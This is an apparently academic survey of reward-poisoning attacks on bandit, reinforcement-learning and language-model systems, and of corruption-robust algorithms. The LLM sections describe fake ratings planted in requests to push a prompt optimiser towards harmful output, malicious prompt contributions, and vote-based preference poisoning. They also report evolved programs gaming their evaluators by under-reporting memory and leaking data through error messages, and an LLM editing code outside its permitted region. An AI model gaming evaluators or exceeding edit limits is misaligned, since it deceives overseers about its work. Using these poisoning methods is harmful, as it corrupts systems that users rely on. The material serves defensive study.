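"Unattackable" here means that the total corruption needed to promote one particular target must grow at least as fast as the number of rounds. The shop may still be vulnerable through another target. Its plain and cold banners both earn 1 penny, so a rival who only wants the shop to lose money can promote the cold banner instead and do the same damage.

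The protection also depends on the learner. The theorem shows that some low-regret algorithm resists the attack, and its proof uses LinUCB. Ordinary UCB also has low regret, but it ignores features and keeps a separate average for each banner. Jun and colleagues' attack would steer it to the plain banner by changing rewards by a total of order log T. The shop is protected only if its learner uses the shared formula and that formula is correct. If warm colours helped large banners but hurt small ones, LinUCB could settle on the wrong banner even without an attacker.

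An attack may also be practical when the total falsification it needs grows in proportion to T. Promoting the plain banner requires falsifying the feedback by about 1.1 pence per visitor and costs the shop 2 pence per visitor. Someone who can rewrite the shop's database may not care how large the changes are. The growth rate matters most to attackers who pay for each change or risk detection each time, and it matters only when the run is long.

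### Choosing several items at once

Some learners choose a set of items in each round, such as five films to recommend or the road segments in a route, and then see a score for each item. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) works out when an attacker can steer such a learner to a target set. It measures the size of an attack by the number of item scores the attacker changes.

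Fifty films give about 2.1 million possible sets of five. An attacker who had to discredit them one at a time might need longer than the whole run, even if the corruption needed per set grew only with log T. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore also require the attack to start working within a number of rounds polynomial in the number of items.

Their attack leaves the scores of the target's items alone and reports the worst possible score for all other items. If the target set, at its true value, then beats every other set, the attack succeeds with little corruption against every learner with low enough regret. If another set still wins, some learner picks the target in at most half of the rounds under any attack that uses little corruption. This guarantee too falls well short of safety, because the learner may still pick the target in half of the rounds.

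The attack nearly always succeeds against a learner that recommends lists of films. The model assumes that a user reads down the list and clicks on the first film that appeals. The attacker makes every film outside the target list appear to get no clicks, so swapping one in can only reduce the chance of a click. The attacker cannot control the order of the list, because every order gives the same chance of a click. The attack also works on a learner that looks for the cheapest set of cables to connect all the buildings in a network. Every set without a spare cable has the same number of cables, so any rival to the target set must replace at least one target cable with one that appears to have the maximum cost.

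Differences in the number of segments between routes sometimes protect the learner. Suppose each segment has a loss between 0 and 1, and the target route has three segments with a loss of 0.8 each, or 2.4 in total. The attacker can make a two-segment rival appear to have a loss of at most 2, so the attack fails. If the target's segments have a loss of 0.6 each, the total is 1.8 and the attack works. Without the limit on losses, the attacker could succeed in the first case by reporting 1.3 for each rival segment, or 2.6 in total. In other problems, every item in a rival set may also be in the target set, and the attacker then cannot make the rival look worse without altering the target's scores.

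Balasubramanian and colleagues tested routes on part of the Flickr social network, with 1,892 nodes and 7,052 links. For randomly generated target routes, the number of scores the attacker changed grew more slowly than the length of the run, and the learner settled on the target. For targets constructed to fail the condition, the attacker had to keep changing scores at a steady rate, and the learner hardly ever picked the target.

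An attacker who doesn't know the true averages may be unable to exploit a problem that is attackable in principle. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with many pairs of items, any of which would satisfy the attacker. With their free parameter set to 0.1, one special pair is worth 1.9 and every other pair 1.7. A safe option is always worth 1.8, and its value gives no information about any item. Only the special pair is worth more than the safe option, so the attacker has to find out which pair that is.

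To examine a pair, the attacker must get the learner to choose it by making one of its items look good and the corresponding items in all the other pairs look almost worthless. To examine the next pair, the attacker must then make an item look good after it has already received many bad scores. Each move to a new pair takes roughly ten times as many rounds as the one before, so examining ten pairs could take around a billion rounds.

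The paper's conclusion that attacks on combinatorial learners are difficult in practice seems too strong, since it rests on this one carefully built example. For lists of films and networks of cables, the attacker can pick almost any target and use the simple attack without knowing the averages.

### Feeding the learner a false world

In reinforcement learning, actions also change later states, and a policy specifies an action for every state. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method, environment poisoning, for making a learner adopt the attacker's target policy. The attacker designs a false environment in which the target policy is best, and gives the learner the experience it would have had there. A learner with low regret then follows the target policy at nearly every step.

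With 100 states and two actions, the target policy has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 rivals. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to beat 100 of them, those that differ from the target in a single state. Suppose one of these rivals takes action a in state s. It earns an average of ρ′ per step, while the target policy earns ρ. To put the target ahead by a margin ε, the attacker lowers the reward for taking a in s by

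(ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ

where μ is the share of its time that the rival policy spends in s. If the result is negative, no change is necessary. For example, if the rival earns 0.4, the target earns 0.3, the margin is 0.1 and the rival spends a quarter of its time in s, the reduction is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

An attack that changes rewards always succeeds in this model, because the learner keeps separate records for each combination of state and action and the attacker can report any reward. An attacker might instead change which state follows an action, for example by pushing the learner towards the worst state whenever it departs from the target policy. This doesn't work if every action in every state gives the same reward, because no state is then worse than any other. In a test world with four states, no attack of this kind could give the target policy a margin above 0.85.

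As in bandit problems, altering the feedback for the target policy's actions requires a lot of corruption. Rakhsha and colleagues simulated this with four states and a target policy of always moving right. When the attacker left the feedback for the target's actions alone, the average corruption per step fell towards zero. When the attacker also altered that feedback, the total corruption grew in proportion to time. This does not apply to a learner that plans from a single description of the world. The attacker then alters the description only once, and changing the rewards for the target's actions can greatly reduce the corruption needed.

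### The condition for linear decision processes

Large problems have too many states for a learner to keep a separate record of each, so learners again rely on shared features. In a linear decision process, the learner plays episodes of H steps, and both the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend linearly on d features of the current state and action. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when reward poisoning can succeed in these problems.

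Suppose a robot can drive fast or slowly in a kitchen and a hall, and its features record only its speed. An attacker wants it to drive fast in the kitchen and slowly in the hall. No weights on speed can favour both, so the attacker fails. If the robot had a separate weight for each combination of room and speed, the attacker could succeed by lowering the reward for slow driving in the kitchen and for fast driving in the hall.

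The general test looks for false reward weights, one set for each step of the episode, that give the target policy the largest lead ε under these conditions:

- In every state that the target policy reaches, the value of its action exceeds that of any other action by at least ε. An action's value includes the rewards that the learner can expect later in the episode.
- The target policy's actions keep their true rewards in those states.
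- The weights for each step have a length of at most √d.

The target policy is attackable if and only if the largest ε is above zero. With one-step episodes, this becomes the test for linear bandits. In longer episodes, the attacker can also make an earlier departure from the target policy look like a mistake by falsely lowering later rewards.

The two halves of the result have different assumptions. If ε is positive, an attacker who knows the true rewards and transitions can steer any learner with low regret, using total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof of impossibility covers only one learner, LSVI-UCB, which applies the idea of LinUCB to episodes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe it as a standard algorithm with no special protection, but their proof changes its regularisation, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero. This pull is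 constant in the original algorithm but grows with the square root of the number of episodes in the modified one. The change provides part of the robustness, but the modified algorithm may learn more slowly. Its guaranteed regret over T episodes is of the order of T^(3/4) instead of √T, or about 32,000 instead of 1,000 for a million episodes if other factors are ignored.

They also propose a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't know the environment. The attack cost is on the order of T^(3/4), under conditions that include the first stage succeeding and the learner staying within a set of states for which the attacker has verified the calculations. A result of "non-attackable" means only that this attack has failed, and a different one might still work.

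### Tests on simulated robots

Real control problems are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a program to find features that make them approximately linear. They used four standard simulated tasks. In one, a legged robot should run forwards and the attacker wants it to run backwards. In another, a car should climb one hill and the attacker wants it to climb the opposite one. For each task, they collected 100 feature sets that the test classed as attackable and 100 it classed as robust. They then ran attacks lasting up to 20,000 episodes on learners that used these features.

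The learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97 to 100 per cent of cases with the attackable features, depending on the task, and in 7 to 12 per cent with the robust features. Errors in the linear approximation may account for some of the successes with robust features, and the theorem allows an attack on a robust problem to succeed if the attacker corrupts the feedback heavily. As the theory predicts, the total corruption kept growing without levelling off in 92 to 100 per cent of the robust cases.

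Both classes came from the same tasks. Training involves chance, so the learned features could make the robot easy to steer in one run and hard to steer in the next. A designer therefore can't label a task as permanently robust, and would have to repeat the test whenever the learner's features change.

The test also needs accurate inputs. In artificial problems with 20 states and 5 actions, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added noise to the reward weights before running the test. At the highest noise level, the result stayed the same in at least 98 per cent of clear cases, but in only 60 per cent of cases where ε was within 0.1 of zero. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the result, but even a little noise in the features often changed it.

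## Language-model systems tuned from scores and ratings

A bandit algorithm does arithmetic on scores that it receives separately from user input. A language model that tunes a prompt, by contrast, usually receives its scores as text alongside users' own words, so an attacker can mislead it with text that looks like a score. Other systems train the language model itself on ratings from the public, which an attacker may be able to corrupt with only a user account.

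### Prompt optimisers

Most chat assistants start each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. A prompt optimiser improves these instructions by trial and error:

1. The assistant answers a batch of requests using the current system prompt.
2. A scoring program, often another model, rates each answer.
3. A language model, the optimiser, reads the requests, answers and scores, and writes a new system prompt.

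Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied attackers who control some of the requests and, in some experiments, the scores, but cannot change the model's weights or the optimiser's code. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as both assistant and optimiser, using the TextGrad method. Each run began with a one-line prompt asking for a helpful assistant and lasted 50 steps, with ten requests per step. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a safe assistant should refuse. Zhao and colleagues used 100 of them for optimisation and kept 300 for testing. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the assistant produced harmful content.

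| What the optimiser received | Rate at the start | Highest rate in 50 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, true helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests, true correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| Harm scores in place of helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| Fake ratings inside the requests | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| The same, with only a tenth of requests harmful | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
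| Fake ratings, with user text marked | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

(The columns are rounded separately.)

Harmful requests alone made the assistant slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimiser added instructions to refuse such requests, although its task was only to increase helpfulness. The helpfulness score probably gave some credit for refusing, because the attack success rate rose by 0.18 when Zhao and colleagues scored answers for correctness instead. A poorly chosen score can thus cause much of the harm an attacker intends.

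The largest increase came from falsifying the scores themselves. The optimiser's instructions still specified helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm, and it optimised for the scores. Someone who took over an outside rating service could do this, and the operator would see only plausible scores.

An attacker with no access to the scores can place fake ratings in the requests. The attacker first tries requests to learn which ones tend to produce harmful answers, then adds text resembling a high rating to those and text resembling a low rating to the rest. The genuine scores arrive unaltered, but the optimiser treats the fake ones as feedback too. The attack raised the rate by 0.23, and by 0.48 when the genuine scores measured correctness. It also lowered the average helpfulness score from 0.61 to 0.57, which might alert an operator who knew what score to expect.

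Zhao and colleagues then enclosed each request in markers, so that the optimiser could tell where the user's text began and ended. This cut the increase from 0.23 to 0.07 and brought the average helpfulness score back to 0.61. Markers do not protect against a false score from the rating service. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who imitates the markers, so a cautious operator would strip any lookalikes from users' text before adding the real ones.

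All these changes compare the start of a run with its worst step, which overstates the typical harm. When the optimiser received harm scores, the harm score averaged 0.18 and peaked at 0.54. With a different optimiser, Trace, it averaged 0.08, no higher than at the start, and peaked at 0.53. Chance also raises the peak. A rate of 7 per cent measured on 300 requests can easily be off by 1.5 percentage points, and the highest of 50 independent measurements would be about 3 points above the average even if nothing had changed. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the 0.07 that remained after marking. The peak is more realistic if the operator deploys whichever prompt scored best, because that is the most harmful prompt when the scores measure harm.

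### Prompts with several contributors

Several organisations can tune a prompt together without sharing their data. Each improves its own copy, and a server merges the copies into one text. In *CPInj*, Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026) tested this with three contributors, one of them malicious. The malicious contributor also used a prompt optimiser, but told it to write instructions that would cause subtle mistakes, survive merging and look harmless.

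After three rounds of merging, accuracy had fallen in all fifteen combinations of three language models and five tests, by 3 to 63 percentage points, with a median of 18. On a test of medical questions, even one malicious contributor in fifteen lowered accuracy. Unlike a cheating volunteer in an evolutionary search, who has to make a bad candidate look good, the attacker never had to falsify a score, because the server merged the prompts without testing them.

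Existing detectors did not reliably protect against the attack. On one mathematics test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82 per cent without the attack and 44 per cent with it, and using one of the detectors lowered the score to 27 per cent. Liao and colleagues had more success with a server that repeatedly rewrites the merged prompt to fit the original task description. This raised accuracy in fourteen of the fifteen combinations, although accuracy in ten of them stayed below its level without an attack.

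### Bad advice with true scores

Some systems also ask a language model, called a critic, to comment on the results so far and recommend what to try next. Its comments influence the search but do not change any scores. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a critic can do in automated model selection, where a program looks for the best way to make predictions from a table of data.

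They prepared 96 complete methods for each dataset, each with its own model type and settings, and scored all of them in advance. A search could try eight. It kept the method with the best score on validation data, and Du and colleagues then judged that method on separate test data. They compared four ways of choosing what to try:

- random choice, without a critic
- a repeat of the random search with different random draws
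- the choices of a language model that reads the earlier results and names the next method
- an ideal search that always picks the untried method with the best validation score

They measured quality by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. The AUC was typically about 0.03 lower, and on one dataset it fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even the ideal search beat random choice by less than 0.01 on every dataset, so a poor critic could lower the AUC far more than a good one could raise it. In one run, the critic's feedback kept praising a method from the first round while recommending worse ones in every later round.

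No attacker was involved in these failures. Larger critics generally did less damage, though Llama-3.3-70B still did worse than random choice on five of six datasets. The original critic's losses almost disappeared when the search could try 20 of 250 methods, and it did no significant harm in five other settings, including forecasting and document retrieval. The large losses may therefore be specific to short searches among a few methods. The experiment used a single response for both the critique and the choice, so it can't show which was at fault.

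Du and colleagues tested how much bad advice a search can withstand by taking a good search rule and replacing each of its choices with probability p. With random replacements, the AUC fell by less than 0.005 even at p = 1, because the search then becomes a random search. Deliberately bad replacements did more damage, but on most datasets p had to reach 0.6 to 0.9 before the AUC fell by more than 0.01.

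A short calculation gives a similar threshold. Let T be the number of rounds and T_sat the number of good choices that the search needs to get close to its best result. If each round is spoiled with probability p, the search makes (1 − p)T good choices on average. This is at least T_sat as long as p is no higher than about

1 − T_sat/T

With eight rounds and a T_sat between 1 and 3, the threshold lies between 0.63 and 0.88, in line with the experiments.

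The formula describes an average, so a search at the threshold still has a more than one-in-three chance of making too few good choices. If the search needs three good choices, p has to be 0.4 or lower to keep that chance below 5 per cent. The measured thresholds are higher, probably because a search that falls one good choice short often still finds a decent method.

Bad advice does limited damage here because the scores are accurate. Suppose the best method so far scores 0.90 and the critic recommends one that scores 0.70. The search tries it, records 0.70 and keeps the earlier method, so the bad advice wastes one round. If an attacker could report the 0.70 as 0.99, the search would keep the inferior method to the end. One false score can therefore do more damage than bad advice in five of the eight rounds.

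For a critic to be worth using, it must make up for the rounds it wastes. Du and colleagues model a critic that picks the best of m random options with probability q, wastes the round with probability β, and otherwise chooses at random. It can beat random search only if

q(m − 1) > β

A critic that picks the best of three options in 30 per cent of rounds must therefore waste fewer than 60 per cent of rounds, and even that may not be enough. If half of all methods share the top score, such a critic finds a top-scoring method in only 46 per cent of rounds when it wastes 30 per cent, whereas random choice finds one in 50 per cent.

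A simple precaution worked fairly well. Whenever the critic's latest recommendation failed to beat the incumbent, the search made its next choice at random. Across six datasets, this raised the average difference relative to random search from −0.0054 to +0.0005, although it did not guarantee a safe result on every dataset.

### Programs that exploit their own evaluator

Language models also improve programs through evolutionary search, as in AlphaEvolve, where an evaluator runs and scores each new program. A program can score higher by exploiting a gap in the evaluator instead of doing the task better, which makes the score misleading even though no outsider has altered it.

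*Vulcan* (2025) gives an example from a search for caching rules, which decide what a computer keeps in its fast memory. After fifty rounds, the evaluator showed improvements of 3 to 5.1 per cent over a simple rule. Part of this came from programs that under-reported the memory they used for their own records, a figure the evaluator relied on them to report.

A similar project, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), found two quite different programs that exploited the same gap. It recommends that the evaluator check directly whether each output is valid, for example whether it has the right size, instead of relying on the final score to expose a problem. At step 1,264 of a longer run, the language model also changed code outside the part that its instructions marked as editable. The software that applied the changes did not enforce that limit.

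Such exploits are not inevitable. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited 90 runs and found two in which programs deliberately sent extra information back to the language model through error messages. One program tested about 150 rules on data it had generated and returned their ranking in an error message. In 120 of 131 failed evaluations, the error message revealed where the evaluator was stored, but no program used that information or read the hidden test data.

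An outside attacker and a program that games its score can both mislead the search by making a bad program a parent of the next generation. Measuring memory use directly would stop the programs in *Vulcan*, and protecting the result on its way to the search would stop an attacker who changes it after the evaluator has calculated it, but neither measure would stop both. An attacker who can submit programs could also exploit the evaluator's gaps on purpose.

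Systems that rewrite their own memory, tools or code can retain the effects of an attack for a long time. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent of this kind, and the effects of all 40 persisted. The attacks targeted the agent in general, not only its scores. Their effects resemble the lasting false beliefs that Clancy and Goergen described in learning radios, but a self-modifying agent can also build a false belief into tools and programs it writes later.

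### How false preferences reach the trained model

Many developers train language models on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to give each answer a number, r, that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

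The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The damage from falsified ratings depends on which ones the attacker changes as well as how many. Suppose people prefer response A to response B in 80 per cent of comparisons. The reward model learns a difference in reward of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If an attacker reverses 30 per cent of the comparisons at random, A wins only 62 per cent and the difference shrinks to 0.49. If the attacker reverses the same number, all from those that A won, A and B tie and the difference disappears.

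The second stage of training magnifies the difference. If the penalty has weight β, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). For example, if β = 0.5 and the model at first gives A and B equally often, it will give A 94 per cent of the time after training on honest ratings, 73 per cent after random reversals, and 50 per cent after selective reversals. The reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated, so false ratings for some answers can affect others with similar features, as in a linear bandit problem.

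Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves without a reward model, is still vulnerable to corrupted feedback. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses a simplified version in which each answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. In this version, reversing a comparison shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore calculate every shift before training begins and look for a set of reversals that together lead to the target behaviour.

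This also gives a minimum number of reversals. Let g be the gradient of the honest training objective at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from it. Each reversal can offset at most 2β of that pull, so reaching the target exactly takes at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

reversals, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If g has a length of 50 and β is 0.1, an attacker limited to 200 reversals must fail, because at least 250 are necessary. Even 250 are enough only if all the shifts point in exactly the right direction. In larger neural networks the shifts change during training, so the attacker cannot calculate them once and for all.

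In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested such attacks on the same simplified kind of model, using 160,000 comparisons from the discussion site Reddit. They reversed 48,000 of the comparisons, or 30 per cent, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of what happens in practice. They then measured how far the resulting model differed from one trained on honest data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models give every answer the same probability.

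When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the largest effect on the gradient, ordinary DPO ended at a distance of 0.155. Yang and colleagues' defence discards the comparisons that could do the most damage if reversed, without trying to identify the false ones. It reduced the distance to 0.018. But this test favours the defence, because the defence discarded exactly the 48,000 comparisons that the attacker had reversed.

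An attack was harder to stop when it chose which comparisons to reverse so as to steer the model towards a particular target. A penalty for moving away from the starting model left the distance at 0.130, and discarding comparisons as well lowered it only to 0.118. When the attacker reversed fewer comparisons, the defences could do more harm than the attack, because they discard honest ratings and limit how much the model can change.

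### Votes from ordinary users

Reversing stored comparisons requires access to the data, but the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) can only send requests and vote answers up or down, like any other user. The attacker can't write the answers, but can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then vote for the false one. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model may repeat the false statement to other users.

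Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated answers, of which 10 per cent came from the attacker. They trained the model with KTO, which learns from votes for or against individual answers instead of comparisons between answers. One of the attacker's false claims was about an invented animal. On multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that endorsed such claims rose from 5 to 51 per cent, or to 65 per cent if the attacker's requests had also included the question that other users would ask. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

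The number of false votes mattered more than their proportion of the total. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ratings raised the share of false answers from 34 to 73 per cent. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to counteract them. If many honest users voted on the same subject, the attacker would probably need more votes.

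*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This seems to conflict with *LLM Hypnosis*, but the attacker in the proof wants to impose a complete target policy, whereas the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* only wants to change the answers on one narrow subject.

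The effect was much weaker when users asked open questions. Even with 2,000 false votes among 5,000, the model did not state the invented facts or the false news. With 5,000 among 10,000, it did so in 16 per cent of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. With only 10 per cent false votes, the model left out a standard security check in 60 per cent of its solutions to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write the insecure version, and the votes only had to make it do so more often.

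The training method may also matter. Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable, but report an effect of only 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open-ended ones. They trained only small open models, and commercial developers may filter votes or limit each account's contribution.

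## Algorithms that keep working under a limited amount of corruption

Most of the learners described so far treat every score as genuine, so a small amount of well-placed corruption can mislead them in nearly every later round. A learner can instead allow for an attacker changing its scores by up to C in total. It keeps trying an arm until the evidence against that arm is too strong for that much corruption to explain. Its loss grows with the corruption but stays limited. Robust Bayesian optimisation also works this way, but the idea is simplest in bandit problems.

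### Enlarging UCB's confidence term

UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average because the average may be too low by chance. An attacker can also make it too low. If the alterations to an arm's n scores total at most C, they shift its average by at most C/n, so the simplest defence adds that amount to the bonus. For the version of UCB that Jun and colleagues attacked, the enlarged term for arm i is

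wᵢ = 3σ√(ln t / nᵢ) + C/nᵢ

and the learner picks the arm with the largest sum of average and enlarged term.

A short argument limits how often this learner picks a worse arm. Except in unlikely cases, every arm's reported average lies within its enlarged term of the true average. It follows that:

1. The best arm's sum is at least its true average.
2. A worse arm's sum is at most its true average plus 2w, where w is that arm's enlarged term.
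3. The learner picks the worse arm only if its sum is at least as large as the best arm's, so the gap Δ between them can be at most 2w.

Each pick of the worse arm shrinks w, and the learner stops picking it once 2w falls below Δ.

In the earlier example with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and T = 100,000, an attacker who changed the scores by at most about 138 made plain UCB pick the worse arm more than 99,000 times. If the learner sets C to 138, it can pick the worse arm for the Nth time only while

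1 ≤ 2 × (0.3 × √(11.513/N) + 138/N) = 2.04/√N + 276/N

This holds up to about N = 312. The attacker can therefore make the learner lose about 312 instead of nearly 100,000.

A smaller gap allows more picks, but each pick adds less loss. With a gap of 0.1, the same calculation allows about 4,060 picks and a total loss of 406.

Lykouris and colleagues first proposed the enlarged term for active arm elimination, a relative of UCB. This algorithm tries all remaining arms in turn and drops one when its average falls below another's by more than the sum of their confidence terms. They proved that regret is at most on the order of (log T + C)/Δ, summed over the worse arms. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) reduced the part due to corruption to KC, where K is the number of arms, so small gaps no longer increase it. They also proved that the guarantee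 holds against strong attackers, who see the learner's choice first, because the proof uses only the total change to the scores that the learner receives.

The defence makes the algorithm perform worse when nobody attacks. In the example, plain UCB with uncorrupted scores picks the worse arm once or twice in 100,000 rounds. With C set to 138, the defended version picks it about 150 times, because it has to rule out a possible attack.

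### Setting C too low or too high

An attacker who slightly exceeds the assumed limit can do far more damage than one who stays within it. Suppose the learner in the example still assumes a limit of 138, and the attacker lowers the better arm's first score by 141. The arm's average is then about −140, and its enlarged term of at most 139 is too small to offset this. The learner never tries the arm again and loses 1 in nearly every round, so exceeding the limit by 3 raises the possible loss from about 312 to almost 100,000.

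Limiting the size of each change increases the total corruption this attack needs. If the attacker can lower a score by at most 2, keeping the learner away from the better arm takes about 150 changes, for a total corruption of about 300, which is still only about twice the assumed limit. Wang and colleagues describe the guarantee as "robust-or-not" because the learner's regret may grow in proportion to T when corruption exceeds the limit.

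A very high C is safer but increases the learner's loss. At C = 1,000, the learner in the example loses about 1,020 even if all its scores are honest. A designer who doesn't know how much an attacker can corrupt the scores has to choose between accepting extra loss in every run and risking complete failure in some.

### Why a loss of order C is unavoidable

In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) give a simple proof that no learner can do much better. Suppose one arm, chosen at random, always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the expected total corruption is C. During these rounds, each arm is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, so the learner can't tell which is better and picks the worse one about half the time. It therefore loses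 about C, even if it knows C in advance and the attacker can't see its choices.

A strong attacker can cause a loss of order KC. In a construction by Wang and colleagues, one of K arms has a positive reward and the rest always earn 0. Whenever the learner picks the good arm, the attacker reports 0. With ten arms, a reward of 1 and a budget C of 138, the attacker can do this for 138 picks. In the first 690 rounds, the learner can pick at most five arms 138 times each. If the good arm is one of the others, the learner has picked it at most 137 times, so it has seen only zeros and lost at least 553.

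A weak attacker has to plan the false zero for every round, even when the learner picks another arm, so a budget of 138 hides the good arm for only 138 rounds, however many arms there are.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

When the corruption budget C is unknown, a learner can run several copies of an algorithm that tolerate different amounts of corruption. Lykouris and colleagues start with a simpler version for known C, which uses one fast copy and one slow copy. Bogunovic and colleagues later adapted this pair for Fast-Slow GP-UCB. The slow copy runs with probability 1/C in each round and learns only from the rounds in which it runs, so it receives about 1 unit of corruption on average, however the attacker spreads the budget over time.

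The version for unknown C has about log₂ T copies, or layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Over 100,000 rounds there are about 17 layers. Layer 8 runs once in 256 rounds on average, so if total corruption is 138, that layer receives only about half a unit of it on average. When one layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. If a fast layer has wrongly dropped the best arm, the learner may keep playing that layer's remaining arms for a while, but a slower layer eventually eliminates these worse arms. If this leaves the fast layer with no arms, the learner picks one from the fastest layer that still has some.

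This correction can take a long time because the first layer slow enough to withstand the corruption runs about once in C rounds, and so learns about C times more slowly. The regret bound is therefore the product of C, the number of arms, the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms, and two logarithmic factors. Without corruption, the bound is about log T times that of UCB.

### Giving bad arms another chance

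Gupta and colleagues avoid most of this multiplication with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before when scores are uncorrupted, and estimates every arm's gap from the previous epoch alone. It picks each arm in proportion to 1/(estimated gap)², so an arm that seemed to trail by 0.1 gets 25 times as many picks as one that seemed to trail by 0.5.

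If an attacker discredits the best arm in one epoch, the learner still tries it in the next and can correct the mistake. The influence of a false score on later gap estimates falls by a factor of eight per epoch, while the epochs grow by a factor of about four, so the extra loss halves each time. The total regret is of the order of

KC + log² T × (the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms)

With ten arms and nine gaps of 0.1, each unit of corruption can add about 10 to the regret. In the layered method's bound, it can add about 900, ignoring constants and logarithms.

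However, BARBAR's proof requires the algorithm to pick each arm at least 1,024 × ln(8K log₂ T/δ) times per epoch on average, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For two arms, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that is about 8,800 picks of the worse arm in the first epoch alone, compared with 312 for the enlarged UCB under attack. With ten arms, the first epoch would take more than the 100,000 rounds available. A practical version would need a much smaller constant, which the proof doesn't cover.

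The factor K in BARBAR's bound can also reflect actual losses. Suppose the best arm earns 1 and the others earn 0, and the attacker reports 0 for the best arm throughout one epoch of C rounds. All arms then look equally good, so the learner tries them equally often in the next epoch, which is about K times as long, and loses about (K − 1)C. Later variants reduced the corruption term to C.

Extra knowledge about the attack allows simpler defences. If all the corruption comes at the start, a learner can discard its data and restart at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Gupta and colleagues show that ordinary arm elimination with these restarts loses only about C more than usual, ignoring logarithmic factors, even without being given C or the time the attack ended.

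### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018) started from algorithms like Exp3, which are designed for settings where an opponent may choose all the losses, and looked for one that also does well when losses are merely random. Their algorithm, Tsallis-INF, picks an arm at random in each round, with lower probabilities for arms that have higher estimated total losses. To estimate these totals, it divides each observed loss by the probability of having picked that arm.

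In Exp3, the probability of choosing an arm falls exponentially as its total loss rises above the best arm's. In Tsallis-INF, it falls roughly as the inverse square of the difference, so an arm with a bad record is more likely to be tried again. Without corruption, the probability of choosing an arm with gap Δ in round t is of the order of 1/(Δ²t). A gap of 0.1 gives about 1 per cent after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Much less exploration would make the learner too likely to settle on the wrong arm, and much more would itself add too much loss.

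The algorithm needs to know neither C nor T. Its regret has the order

S + √(CS)

where S is log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms. The square root seems to contradict the lower bound of order C, but Zimmert and Seldin measure regret on the altered losses. In the coin-toss attack above, both arms look the same, so a learner has almost no regret on the altered scores while it loses about C in true reward. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, make this correction and give the bound on true regret as order C + K log T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap.

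*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightened the square-root term for large total corruption C. With two arms, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 5,000, the paper's constants lower that term from about 2,700 to 2,100. This improvement is small compared with the correction for true rewards, which can be as large as 10,000 here.

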